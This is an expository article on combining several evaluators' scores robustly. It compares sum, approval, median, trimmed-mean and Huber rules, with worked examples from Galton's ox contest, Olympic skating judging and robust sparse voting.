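# Approval voting, score compression and outliers: combining evaluators' judgements when one of them may be badly wrong

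## Why one extreme score can decide a panel's verdict

Juries, grant committees, skating judges and peer reviewers all need a rule for turning scores into one choice when several evaluators each score every option. An evaluator can be a person or a program, as long as it returns a number. Most panels add the scores, which is easy to explain and uses each score at full precision. But a score far from the others moves the total far more than they do, and in a small panel it can decide the outcome.

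Statisticians and social choice theorists (who study how groups turn individual judgements into collective ones) have developed rules that limit how much one evaluator's contribution can vary, an approach called range compression. A panel can clip scores to a fixed band, replace them with ranks, or record only whether each score reaches a cut-off. Approval voting, an election method in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins, takes the last form. Compression protects the panel from a bad extreme score but discards part of what the evaluators reported, so whether to use it depends a good deal on how often the panel's extreme scores are wrong.

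### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose n evaluators score several options, and let sᵢ(X) be the raw score, before any processing, that evaluator i gives option X. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines a rule for combining scores as a function that takes a complete list of individual judgements and returns one collective judgement. The four rules that matter most here each give every option a combined score, and the panel picks the option with the highest.

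- The *sum rule* adds the raw scores: S(X) = s₁(X) + s₂(X) + … + sₙ(X). Averaging divides every total by the same n and so picks the same winner.
- The *approval count* needs a cut-off c. A(X) is the number of evaluators whose score sᵢ(X) is at least c.
- The *median rule* takes the middle score. With the scores for X in ascending order and n odd, M(X) is the one in place (n + 1)/2. With n even there are two middle scores, and the panel needs a convention for choosing between them.
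- The *trimmed mean* drops the k highest and k lowest scores for an option and averages the n − 2k that remain.

These rules need different amounts of information from the scores. Dietrich and List point out that an average is meaningful only if the scale is not arbitrary. For example, experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity will have one average on a linear scale and a different one on a logarithmic scale. The median only requires that the scores can be ordered from low to high. An approval count requires even less, since each evaluator only has to judge whether an option is above or below a threshold.

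### A panel of five

Five evaluators score two options, X and Y, on a scale that ends at 100. They agree more than most panels do, and each scores X exactly six points above Y. Then the fifth evaluator's score for Y changes from 57 to 100, while every other score stays the same.

| | X | Y, as first scored | Y, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| Evaluator 2 | 64 | 58 | 58 |
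| Evaluator 3 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| Evaluator 4 | 65 | 59 | 59 |
| Evaluator 5 | 63 | 57 | 100 |
| Sum | 325 | 295 | 338 |
| Approvals at a cut-off of 62 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 65 | 59 | 60 |
| Trimmed mean (one score off each end) | 65 | 59 | 60 |

Under the sum rule, Y now wins by 13 points, although four of the five evaluators still prefer X and haven't changed their scores. Each of the four favors X by six points, for a total of 24, but the fifth favors Y by 37. The other three rules still pick X. The approval count treats the 100 as one approval, just as it would a 62. Y's median and trimmed mean each rise by only one point.

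Approval counting gave a good result partly because of where the panel set the cut-off. If the panel had set it at 70, X would have had no approvals and Y would have had one, so the stray 100 would have decided the verdict. At 55, the two options would have tied with five approvals each.

### Where an extreme score comes from

An outlier is a score far from the others, and it may be correct. The fifth evaluator may have given the 100 by mistake, by pressing the wrong key or scoring another option on Y's form. Or the evaluator may want Y to win and have noticed that a 100 raises the total more than an honest 57. Dietrich and List describe this temptation under averaging, where a panel member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise the result by reporting a higher estimate than he or she believes. In either case the 100 is a gross error, meaning an outlier that is wrong. The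 term doesn't cover the small imprecision in everybody's scores.

The fifth evaluator may instead be right. Suppose X and Y are grant proposals, and only this evaluator has heard that another laboratory has just got Y's method to work. Then Y deserves its 100, and the other four have missed something.

X should win if the 100 is a mistake or a manipulation, and Y should win if it reflects a discovery. The ten scores are the same in all three cases, so any rule that uses only the scores picks the same winner each time. The sum rule picks Y, which is right only if the 100 reflects a discovery, while the approval count picks X, which is right only if it doesn't. Designers can choose a rule based on which kind of outlier they expect more often, or look for information beyond the scores.

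Figure skating shows how hard the second course can be. The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, uses a trimmed mean. According to the ISU, up to nine judges mark each element, and the panel's mark is the average after the highest and lowest marks are dropped. At the Winter Olympics in February 2026, a French couple won the ice dance by 225.82 points to the Americans' 224.39, according to the Associated Press report *French duo beats U.S. stars Madison Chock and Evan Bates* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that the French judge had favoured the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance, and that the Americans would have won without that judge's scores. The ISU said a range of scores was normal and stood by the result. More than 10,000 people signed a petition for an investigation.

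The judge's marks could reflect either cheating or an honest preference for the French style of skating. In the 2002 Olympic scandal, which also involved a French judge, the finding of misconduct came from an investigation into alleged vote-swapping.

Trimming works well against a wild score like the 100 in the table but poorly against a steady bias. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026), a study of nationalistic bias among skating judges, models a nine-judge panel in which one judge adds a premium for a compatriot. Unless the premium is large compared with the ordinary disagreement among judges, that judge's mark is often not the highest on the panel, so it isn't trimmed. For the typical judge, about 97% of the premium reaches the trimmed score. Even among the cases the ISU had investigated, trimming removed a substantial share of the bias only in the most extreme ones.

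Sometimes the evaluators themselves can provide the extra information. The data science podcast Data Skeptic has described a method in which researchers ask people for an answer and a guess at how others will answer. The researchers treat an answer that is more popular than expected as more likely to be true. On a question about Philadelphia, the majority was wrong, but the correct answer came up much more often than people had predicted.

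### Galton and the cranks

The British statistician Francis Galton discussed how a jury should fix damages or a committee should settle on a grant in *One Vote, One Value*, a letter to *Nature* dated 28 February 1907. According to Karl Pearson's summary in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* (1924), Galton argued that every voter should have the same authority, and that an average fails to ensure this because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*). Galton proposed using the median instead.

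Galton had two separate arguments for the median. The first is that if the jury names any sum above the median, more than half of its members think it too much, and if it names any sum below, more than half think it too little. This holds even where there is no true figure. The second, made in a later letter, *The Ballot-Box* (1907), is that removing any one value shifts the median by only half a place, while in a short series it may change the mean a great deal. *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation* (Levy and Peart, 2002) reprints the two earlier pieces of 1907 and places them in the history of robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are bad.

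The argument from majorities applies to a jury naming one sum, but not fully to a panel choosing between options. Suppose three evaluators give X the scores 60, 40 and 70, and Y the scores 50, 45 and 75, respectively. X has the higher median, 60 against 50, yet two of the three prefer Y. The argument from influence still holds for the panel, because it applies to each option's scores separately.

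Galton also considered panels that would rather raise hands than write down numbers. In *The Median Estimate* (1899) the members vote on two cut-off sums, A and B, showing how many want less than A and how many want less than B. Galton then assumed that the members' figures follow the bell curve and read the median off a table. In the worked example, 40% want less than 100 and 80% want less than 500. On the bell curve, this puts 100 at 0.38q below the median m and 500 at 1.25q above it, where q is the distance from the median to a quartile. Solving 100 = m − 0.38q and 500 = m + 1.25q gives a median of 193.

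The same two equations give q as about 245, which puts a quarter of the committee below minus 52. Nobody proposes a negative grant, so the bell curve fits poorly even in the example chosen to illustrate it. Two head counts can recover a median, but the estimate is only as good as the assumed curve. Galton also wanted the members to test the result with a second vote on two new sums. He asked for "an honourable understanding" that nobody would shift from their first opinion in that vote, but a manipulator could not be trusted to keep it.

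### The ox at Plymouth

A week after the letter on cranks, Galton published data in *Vox Populi* (1907). Visitors to a cattle show in Plymouth had paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards, set aside 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787 guesses by weight. The published median was 1,207 lb and the published weight of the ox was 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb or 0.8%. Galton thought the result reflected better on democratic judgement than might have been expected.

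A reader named Hooker estimated from Galton's table that the mean was about 1,196 lb, and wrote in to ask about it. Galton replied that it was 1,197 lb but did not mention that this was much closer to the true weight than the median was. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers at University College London. The organiser's letter gives the weight of the ox as 1,197 lb, and the middle card of the 787 reads 1,208 lb. Galton's draft has the right median and the right error, 11 lb, but miscopies the weight as 1,198 lb, so the subtraction does not work out. Somebody fixed the sum before publication by changing the median instead of the weight. With the correct figures, the median was off by 11 lb and the mean was exact. Only one competitor did as well as the mean. Wallis adds that trimming more cards from both ends moves the estimate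 from the mean towards the median and makes it worse at every step.

The popular version of the story uses the mean. James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with it, and Levy and Peart accused him of misreporting Galton. They had missed the letter in which Galton gives the mean, and they apologised. The blog post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* on Overcoming Bias reproduces the exchange. Levy and Peart rightly held to their larger point that Galton computed the mean when a reader asked and went on recommending the median.

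The robust rule, the median, did worse than the mean here, by about 1% of the ox's weight. Chance in who entered the competition does not explain the gap. Pearson calculated a standard deviation of 61.9 lb for the guesses, so the chance error in the mean of all 787 is only a little over 2 lb. The guesses were lopsided, with the lower quartile 46 lb below the median and the upper quartile 28 lb above it. The longer tail of low guesses pulled the mean down by 11 lb, to where the true weight happened to be. The extreme guesses were useful in this crowd, but the median gave them no more weight than any others. Galton could not explain the lopsidedness, and one contest gives no reason to expect the next crowd's guesses to be lopsided in the same direction.

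The data were also unusually clean. Galton thought the sixpenny fee had deterred practical jokers, and the unreadable cards had already been removed. Dietrich and List imagine a few competitors writing down zero or a million pounds by mistake, which would have left the median where it was. But a single card reading a million pounds, added to the 787, would have raised the mean from 1,197 lb to about 2,465 lb, further from the truth than almost every competitor's guess. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains that the median cannot fail in that way, because it is always at least as close to the true value as all the guesses on the other side of the median from that value, which make up about half of the total.

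## How far one evaluator can move the result under each rule

A guess of a million pounds could have badly distorted the mean at Plymouth because the competition set no upper limit on guesses. Most panels cap scores, which already limits the harm one evaluator can do. We compare the rules by holding the other n − 1 scores for an option fixed and varying one evaluator's score across the full range the form allows. The largest shift is the distance between the lowest and highest possible combined scores.

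On an unbounded scale, one evaluator can move the average by any amount, because changing one score by d changes the average of n scores by d/n. On a scale of length R, a score can change by at most R, so the average can move by at most R/n. With five evaluators on a 0 to 100 scale, that limit is 20 points.

Clipping shortens the scale after the evaluators have scored the options. Suppose the panel of five treats every score above 70 as 70 and every score below 50 as 50. The scale is then effectively 20 points long, so one evaluator can move the average by at most 4 points. The stray 100 for Y now counts as 70, which brings Y's total to 308, and X still wins with 325. However, someone has to guess beforehand where sensible scores will lie. If all five evaluators give one option 75 and another 95, both options end up with 70 from everyone and the difference between them is lost.

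The Swiss statistician Peter Huber devised a version in the 1960s that lets the scores place the band. The panel picks a limit h, and the combined score T is the number that solves

ψ(s₁ − T) + ψ(s₂ − T) + … + ψ(sₙ − T) = 0,

where ψ(u) equals u when u lies between −h and h, equals h when u is larger, and equals −h when u is smaller. This makes T the average of the scores after clipping them to the band from T − h to T + h. Take h = 5 and Y's scores after the change. The four ordinary scores contribute 238 − 4T, the 100 contributes only 5, and so T = 243/4 = 60.75, where the plain average is 67.6. A million in place of the 100 would also give 60.75, and a score of zero would give 58.25, so the largest shift is 2.5 points. In general it is 2h/(n − 1), as long as the other scores all lie within h of the result.

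For the trimmed mean and the median, the limit depends on the other evaluators. Without evaluator 5, the scores for Y are 58, 59, 60 and 61. If the fifth score is very low, the trimmed mean drops it and the 61 and averages 58, 59 and 60. If it is very high, the trimmed mean drops it and the 58 and averages 59, 60 and 61. The largest shift is therefore (61 − 58)/3, or one point. In general, the largest shift is (zₙ₋ₖ − zₖ)/(n − 2k), where z₁ to zₙ₋₁ are the other scores in ascending order and k scores are dropped from each end. The median of an odd panel can move only between the two middle scores of the others, here 59 and 60.

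Figure skating uses the same arithmetic. According to the ISU, judges grade each element from −5 to +5, and in ice dance each step changes the element's value by 16% of its base value. If the other eight marks run from +2 to +4, the ninth judge can shift the panel's mark by at most 2/7 of a step, or about 4.6% of the base value, and a +5 from that judge has the same effect as a +4.

These limits are tight only when the other evaluators agree. Suppose four of them split into two camps and score an option 10, 10, 90 and 90. The fifth evaluator can then put the median anywhere from 10 to 90, a shift of 80 points, but can move the trimmed mean by only 26.7 points and the plain average by only 20. On a bounded scale, one evaluator can therefore move the median further than the average.

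An approval count moves by at most one vote whatever the others do.

### Equal caps, unequal weights

Approval voting and score voting put the same cap on how far one ballot can move an option's result. In score voting, each voter grades every option on a fixed scale, and the highest total wins. If there are n voters and the scale runs from 0 to 1, one ballot can change an option's average score by at most 1/n, which is also the most it can change the option's approval share under approval voting.

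The difference lies in how much the other ballots weigh. A moderate evaluator who scores two options 0.6 and 0.5 moves the gap between their totals by 0.1. An extreme one who scores them 0 and 1 moves it by a full 1, so it takes ten moderates to cancel one extremist. With a cut-off of 0.55, the moderate approves one option and not the other, and moves the gap by one vote, exactly as the extremist does. The cut-off leaves the extremist's power as it was and raises the moderate's tenfold. (It also treats the moderate's slight preference as if it were a strong one, which is the cost in information.)

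This works only for evaluators whose two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7 or 0.4, the moderate contributes nothing to the gap, while the extremist still contributes one vote. The moderate would have more influence under the plain sum.

Clipping lies between score voting and approval voting. It raises scores below a to a, lowers scores above b to b, and rescales the band from a to b to run from 0 to 1. If the band is the whole scale, this is score voting, and as the band narrows to a point it becomes an approval count. Let v be the lead an honest ballot gives X over Y after rescaling, where an extreme ballot for Y gives Y a lead of 1. In the panel of five, each honest evaluator puts X six points ahead. The value of v is 0.06 on the full scale, 0.3 in the band from 50 to 70, and 1 with a cut-off of 62.

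### Counting the ballots that must go bad

Suppose that some of the five ballots are corrupt, by mistake or by design, and that each corrupt ballot gives X 0 and Y 100. If every honest ballot has the same weight v, Y wins once m > (n − m)v, where m is the number of corrupt ballots and n is the total. Y needs one corrupt ballot to win when v = 0.06, two when v = 0.3 and three when v = 1. In a panel of a hundred, Y needs six corrupt ballots under the sum rule (v = 0.06) and 51 under the approval count (v = 1).

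The trimmed mean and the median have to be checked directly. The table starts from the original scores, before evaluator 5's change. The middle column shows how far evaluator 5 alone can shift Y's combined score, and the last column shows the fewest corrupt ballots needed for Y to win.

| Rule | Largest shift for Y | Corrupt ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule, as an average | 20 points | 1 |
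| Average after clipping to 50–70 | 4 points | 2 |
| Huber's estimator, h = 5 | 2.5 points | 2 |
| Huber's estimator, h = 3 | 1.5 points | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 1 point | 2 |
| Median | 1 point | 3 |
| Approval count, cut-off 62 | 1 vote of 5 | 3 |

The trimmed mean handles one bad ballot very well but fails with two. If evaluators 4 and 5 are both corrupt, the rule drops one of Y's two 100s and averages the other with 60 and 61, which gives 73.7. X falls to 43.3. Only three scores remain after trimming, so the remaining bad score counts for a third of the result, compared with a fifth in a plain average. With the same two bad ballots, the median still puts X ahead by 64 to 61.

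Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, which Hampel (1971) defined in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* as the share of bad data at which an estimate becomes worthless. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) gives the trimmed mean as the standard example. If it drops a fraction α of the scores at each end, its breakdown point is α, because any larger share of outliers on one side can force any result. A single bad score can do the same to a plain average, however large the panel.

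No rule can withstand corruption of half the scores if adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to its result. MIT lecture notes titled *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) contain a short proof. Suppose two scores are near 60 and two are near 1,060. Either pair could be the honest one, so a rule that withstood corruption of half its data would have to return a result near 60 and also near 1,060, which is impossible. The median comes as close to this limit as any rule can. So does Huber's estimator, and Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the breakdown point is one half for any such estimator whose ψ never decreases and has an upper limit.

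That result holds for every value of h, yet in the table h = 5 fails at two corrupt ballots and h = 3 at three. The breakdown point measures how much corruption it takes to send an estimate to infinity, and a verdict between two close options can flip long before that. The measure is even less helpful on a bounded scale. According to the lecture notes, a statistic confined to a bounded range has a breakdown point of 1 by the usual definition, because it can't go to infinity. An alternative is to count how many scores must be corrupt to push a result to the end of its scale. For an average of five scores, the answer is all five, yet one corrupt ballot can change which option wins. The corruption count is therefore more useful to a panel that has to choose.

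How much the difference between one, two and three ballots matters depends on how common bad scores are. Hampel collected estimates from engineering, medicine and seismology and judged that 5 to 10% wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception". If each of five ballots has a 10% chance of being bad, independently of the others, at least one is bad 41% of the time, at least two 8% of the time, and at least three less than 1% of the time. These figures overstate the danger because most blunders won't favour Y by the full length of the scale, but they understate it where evaluators tend to make the same mistake.

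### Where the cut-off sits

The approval count has a three in the table because its threshold of 62 falls in the narrow gap between Y's best honest score, 61, and X's worst, 63. Any other threshold would weaken or remove the protection.

| Cut-off | Honest approvals for X | Honest approvals for Y | Corrupt ballots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 58.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 62 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
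| 64.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 66.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At 58.5, three evaluators approve both options, so their ballots don't affect the choice between them. If evaluator 5's ballot is corrupted, the options tie at four approvals each. If evaluator 2's is corrupted as well, Y wins by five to three. At 50, no honest ballot distinguishes between the options, so one corrupt ballot decides the result, as it does under the sum rule.

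The panel can't safely choose the cut-off after seeing the scores, because whoever sets it then can often choose the winner. To fix it beforehand, the panel needs a fair idea of where the leading options will score, and a cut-off that suits one pair of options may be useless for another pair ten points higher. The median needs no cut-off and reaches the same count of three.

### Small errors near the cut-off

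So far one evaluator's score has run over the whole scale. The opposite test is to change it by a hair. Hampel's influence function, which the 1973 survey calls the influence curve, covers both cases. It measures how much a result changes, per unit of added weight, when a tiny share of the data moves to the value x. If T(F) is the result that a rule gives for scores with distribution F, and δₓ stands for a distribution with everything at x, then

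IF(x) = the limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε.

For an average with mean μ, the bracket equals ε(x − μ), so the influence function is x − μ, a straight line that never levels off. For an approval share, let p be the fraction of scores at or above the cut-off. The bracket is then ε(1 − p) if x reaches the cut-off and −εp if it doesn't, so the influence function is flat on both sides of the cut-off and jumps there. The median's influence function has a similar shape, with the jump at the median. Huber's estimator has one proportional to ψ, which slopes in the middle and is flat at both ends.

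One value can move an average without limit, and this matters in real data. Hampel compared several estimates on ten figures that generations of textbooks had used as an example of normally distributed data. Each figure is the difference in extra sleep one patient got from two sleeping drugs. The difference was at most 2.4 hours for nine of the patients and 4.6 for the tenth. Without the 4.6, the mean is 1.24. Including it raises the mean by a tenth of the distance from 1.24 to 4.6, about 0.34, to 1.58. The median is 1.30 with or without it. Nine other estimates, some of which limit outliers and some of which reject them, ranged from 1.24 to 1.40.

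Hampel took two kinds of sensitivity from the curve. The gross-error sensitivity is its greatest height, the worst effect of one wild score. The local-shift sensitivity is its steepest slope, the worst effect of a slight change in a score, such as rounding, which Hampel called "wiggling". For an average on an open scale, the height is infinite and the slope is 1. For an approval share, the height is at most 1 and the slope at the cut-off is infinite. Compressing scores with a cut-off therefore makes large errors matter less and small errors near the cut-off matter more.

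In an example with five evaluators, three score X 61 and Y 62, while the other two score X 90 and Y 40. If a score of 62 or more counts as approval, Y wins by three approvals to two, although X leads by 97 points on the sum. If one of the three then changes each score by a single point, to 62 for X and 61 for Y, X wins by three approvals to two. The same change moves X's lead on the sum from 97 points to 99.

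Noise has the same effect on a smaller scale. An evaluator whose honest opinion of an option is exactly at the cut-off will approve it about half the time, however careful they are, so their vote has a standard deviation of 0.5. If their score on a 0 to 1 scale has a standard deviation of 0.01, the cut-off has made the noise fifty times as large. If their opinion is 0.05 away from the cut-off, the same noise almost never changes the vote. The harm therefore depends on how many opinions are close to the cut-off, and in a contest between two similar options, a useful cut-off will usually have some nearby.

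Hampel considered it more important to limit the effect of gross errors than that of local shifts, and described rounding errors as usually the least harmful kind. His ranking applies to estimates of a quantity, where a small jump is a small error. When a panel of five chooses a winner, a small shift that changes one vote may change the result.

Replacing the approval cutoff with a gradual ramp reduces the effect of small scoring errors. Suppose an option gets no vote for a score of 60 or less, a full vote for 64 or more, and a proportional part of a vote in between, which amounts to clipping scores to a band four points wide. In the panel of five, it still takes three corrupt ballots to make Y win, but a one-point slip now moves at most a quarter of a vote. A wider ramp, from 50 to 70, cuts the effect of a one-point slip to a twentieth of a vote, but two corrupt ballots are then enough to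 make Y win. Some evidence from estimation also favours soft edges. Hampel reports that rules which discard outliers beyond a fixed distance did as well as the best alternatives in computer simulations when the bad values were far from the rest, but considerably worse than many other robust estimators when the data only had somewhat heavier flanks than a bell curve.

The influence function describes only small amounts of contamination, so Hampel also needed the breakdown point. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls wanting to know how far from the ideal data the straight-line approximation could be trusted. The resulting rule of thumb was that extrapolating from the influence function is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable a little beyond half of it. For a median, this means the approximation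 is very accurate up to about one bad score in eight and usable up to a little over one in four. In a panel of five, it is fair for one bad ballot and poor for two.

### When few evaluators score each option

Everything above assumes that honest evaluators outnumber bad ones on every option. A website with millions of videos for users to rate can't count on that, since many videos have one rating or none. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a single malicious voter completely controls an option's median when no honest voter has scored it. That voter also controls the approval share, because one approval out of one is 100%. The raw approval count limits the voter's influence to one vote, but it also rewards options for attracting more raters.

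A voting rule is Lipschitz resilient with constant L if discarding all of one voter's scores never changes any option's result by more than L, whatever the other voters did and however few of them there were. F malicious voters can therefore move an option's result by at most F·L, and the gap between two options by at most 2F·L. Any rule whose results stay on a bounded scale meets this condition when L is the length of the scale, so the aim is a small L.

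The average fails on an unbounded scale because one voter can move it to any value by choosing the right score. The median fails when voters split into two distant camps, as in the earlier example. Allouah and colleagues put equal numbers of voters at 0 and 2L, and when there are two middle values, they use the one nearer zero. One more voter at 2L then moves the median from 0 to 2L, however large the camps are. Allouah and colleagues add that the trimmed mean fails by a similar argument.

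Their repair, the quadratically regularised median, picks the number z that makes

z²/(2L) + |z − s₁| + |z − s₂| + … + |z − sₙ|

as small as possible, with the sum running over the voters who scored the option. Without the first term the answer is the ordinary median. Each voter in effect pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, no matter how far away the score is, and z settles where the pulls balance. The extra term adds a spring that pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L. A lone voter who gives 100 can therefore drag z only to the point where z/L = 1, which is L.

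With L = 10, the option that only one voter scored, at 100, gets 10. Option X, which five voters scored between 63 and 67, gets 50, because five voters together can raise the result to at most 5L. Under the average or the plain median, the single-voter option would have beaten X by 100 to 65.

The general proof uses the slope of the expression. The quadratic term makes the slope rise by at least d/L over any distance d, and removing one voter changes the slope at every point by at most 1. So if the slope crossed zero at z before the removal, it must cross zero within a distance L of z afterwards, which is the bound.

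The drawback is that the rule pulls every option with few voters towards zero, including good ones. X's evaluators all think it is worth about 65, but the rule returns 50, and it takes seven voters of that opinion to get the result above 60. A brilliant proposal that only one person has read also gets 10. Putting the zero point at a neutral score instead of the bottom of the scale would change which options are disadvantaged. A larger L weakens both the pull and the protection against a single evaluator.

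Allouah and colleagues also found a way to get the plain average back when enough people vote. They clip the scores to a band around a regularised median, and the band's half-width, Ln/4, grows with the number of voters, n. Discarding one voter can change the result by up to L/4 by moving the band's centre, L/4 by changing its width, and L/2 by removing a clipped score, for a total of at most L. If every score lies within Δ of zero, the band covers all the scores once n reaches 8Δ/L, and the rule returns their exact mean. For scores within 50 points of a neutral zero and L = 10, that takes 40 voters.

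Voters who each rate only a few options also use the scale differently, and some are harsh on everything. The full algorithm, Mehestan, first estimates how any two voters' scales relate by comparing their scores for the options both have rated. It then combines the adjusted scores with the regularised median. Suppose all the voters agree up to differences of scale, and any two of them have both rated some two options to which each gives different scores. Mehestan then provably recovers their common opinion, up to a choice of scale, once every option has (8/L)·r² voters, where r is the largest difference in score between two options divided by the smallest nonzero difference. With r = 10 and L = 0.1, that is 8,000 voters per option.

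That is a guarantee for the worst case, and far fewer were enough in simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, where each voter scored only a small fraction of the options. With no attackers, setting L = 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly compared with no limit. When the researchers added malicious voters who scored every option, the version without a limit did badly and the limited version did much better. Honest voters scored about 8% of the options in that test, so attackers who made up a tenth of the voters already outnumbered them on a typical option. But with very few scores per voter, Mehestan did worse than a simple median of rescaled scores, because voters had too few scored options in common to compare their scales.

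The simulated honest voters differed only in how they used the scale, and the attackers sent random scores instead of targeting particular options. Real evaluators also disagree about the options themselves, and it is still unknown how much limiting each evaluator's influence worsens the result when they do. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with Lipschitz resilience can always recover a preference shared by a majority, but not all, of the active voters.

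## What a cut-off discards

With a cut-off of 62, a stray 100 counts as only one vote. But an honest 67 and an honest 63 also count as one vote each, so the panel can no longer tell that one evaluator liked the option more than the other did. How much this loss matters depends mostly on where the cut-off is set.

### The value of one vote

Suppose the scores for an option follow a bell curve with an unknown centre μ and a known standard deviation σ, and the evaluators err independently. The average of n raw scores then estimates μ with variance σ²/n.

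With a cut-off c, let z = (c − μ)/σ be its distance from the centre in standard deviations. Write φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) for the area to its left. Each evaluator approves with probability 1 − Φ(z), so the approval share has variance Φ(z)[1 − Φ(z)]/n. If the centre moves by a small amount d, the expected share moves by dφ(z)/σ. To turn the share back into an estimate of μ, the panel has to divide by φ(z)/σ, which multiplies the variance by σ²/φ(z)². In a large panel the variance of the estimate is therefore σ²Φ(z)[1 − Φ(z)]/(nφ(z)²), and the efficiency of the votes, relative to the average of the raw scores, is

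φ(z)² / (Φ(z)[1 − Φ(z)]).

Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, reach the same expression for sensors that can each send only one bit.

| Distance from centre to cut-off | Information kept | Extra evaluators needed to match 100 raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 0.64 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 128 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 272 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 663 |

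When scores are normally distributed, even the best cut-off loses over a third of the information. That cut-off is at the centre and keeps exactly 2/π, and *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) shows that no other yes-or-no question about a score does better. A cut-off two standard deviations out loses more, because only about one evaluator in 44 falls on the far side, and whether a panel of 100 has two such evaluators or three is mostly luck. Heavier tails make the raw average less efficient, and a cut-off can then do better than the average.

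The formula is for large panels but also works well for five evaluators. Suppose X's scores centre on 65 and Y's on 59, with a standard deviation of 10. The sum of five raw scores picks X 83% of the time. Five approval votes with a cut-off of 62 pick X 77% of the time if a coin toss settles ties, about as often as the sum of three raw scores would. With a cut-off of 82, no evaluator approves either option in about three panels out of four, and X wins 58% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from a coin toss alone.

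Differences in harshness can make the loss much larger. Suppose every evaluator scores X exactly six points above Y, but some score both options low and others score both high, again with a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting an evaluator's score for Y from their score for X removes the harshness, so a single raw ballot identifies X as the better option. With a cut-off midway between the two options' average scores, only 24% of evaluators approve X but not Y. In a panel of five, there is a 26% chance that nobody does, and the options tie.

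A panel can't put the cut-off at the centre, because the centre is what it wants to find. Kipnis and Duchi prove that revising the cut-off once is enough to reach the full 0.64 in large samples. A small first group votes on a guessed cut-off, the organiser estimates the centre from the share who approve, and everyone else votes on a cut-off at that estimate. If all the cut-offs must be fixed in advance, no scheme reaches 0.64 except at a few values of the centre.

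Revising the cut-off suits a panel estimating one quantity. A panel choosing between options would need a different cut-off for each option, and about half the evaluators would then approve each one. The organiser would have to compare the estimated centres, because the approval counts would no longer mean anything on their own.

### Three, four and five grades

Adding a third grade recovers about half of the information that a single cut-off loses. Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for the bell curve. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, studied the same problem in digital transmission and computed the cut-offs that minimise the average squared error when a single value replaces every signal in a band. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification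 and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, showed that Cox's expected loss is proportional to this error, so Max's cut-offs also answer Cox's question. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the information kept is one minus Max's error.

| Grades | Best cut-offs, in standard deviations from the centre | Information kept | Extra evaluators needed to match 100 raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
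| 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 57 |
| 3 | −0.61, 0.61 | 0.81 | 23 |
| 4 | −0.98, 0, 0.98 | 0.88 | 13 |
| 5 | −1.24, −0.38, 0.38, 1.24 | 0.92 | 9 |

The formula for a single cut-off is a special case of a sum over grades. A grade that runs from a to b, measured in standard deviations from the centre, contributes [φ(a) − φ(b)]² divided by the share of scores that fall in it. With three grades and the best cut-offs, each outer grade holds 27% of scores and contributes 0.405. The middle grade contributes nothing because φ is the same at both its ends. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, find the same expression in four separate statistical problems, including Cox's.

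More grades also reduce the information lost when a scale is badly placed. A three-grade scale set one standard deviation too high still keeps 0.66 of the information, slightly more than a perfectly placed single cut-off. At two standard deviations too high, it keeps 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a single cut-off misplaced by the same amount. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a note on medical statistics, similarly recommends leaving the variable ungrouped or, failing that, using several groups rather than two. It says the loss with four or five groups may be quite small.

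### When the loss changes the winner

Suppose five evaluators all give option A a score of 63. Four of them give option B 95, and the fifth gives it 58. With the cut-off at 62, A wins by five approvals to four, although B wins on the sum, 438 to 315, and on the median, 95 to 63. Four of the five evaluators prefer B by 32 points, but they approve both options, so the fifth evaluator's five-point preference for A decides the result.

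A wins only if the cut-off is above 58 and no higher than 63. If it is above 63 and no higher than 95, B wins by four approvals to none, and at any other cut-off the options tie. Softer compression also avoids the mistake. Clipping the scores to between 50 and 70 gives B 338 points to A's 315. Even the narrow ramp from 60 to 64, which gives scores inside it a partial vote, puts B ahead by 4 votes to 3.75.

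A cut-off doesn't always favour the option with many weak supporters. Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation*, describe three voters who score x at 6, 8 and 1 out of 10 and y at 5, 7 and 10. Two prefer x, each by a single point, but y has the higher mean and median, and Rolland and colleagues consider it a good compromise. At every cut-off, y either wins or ties with x.

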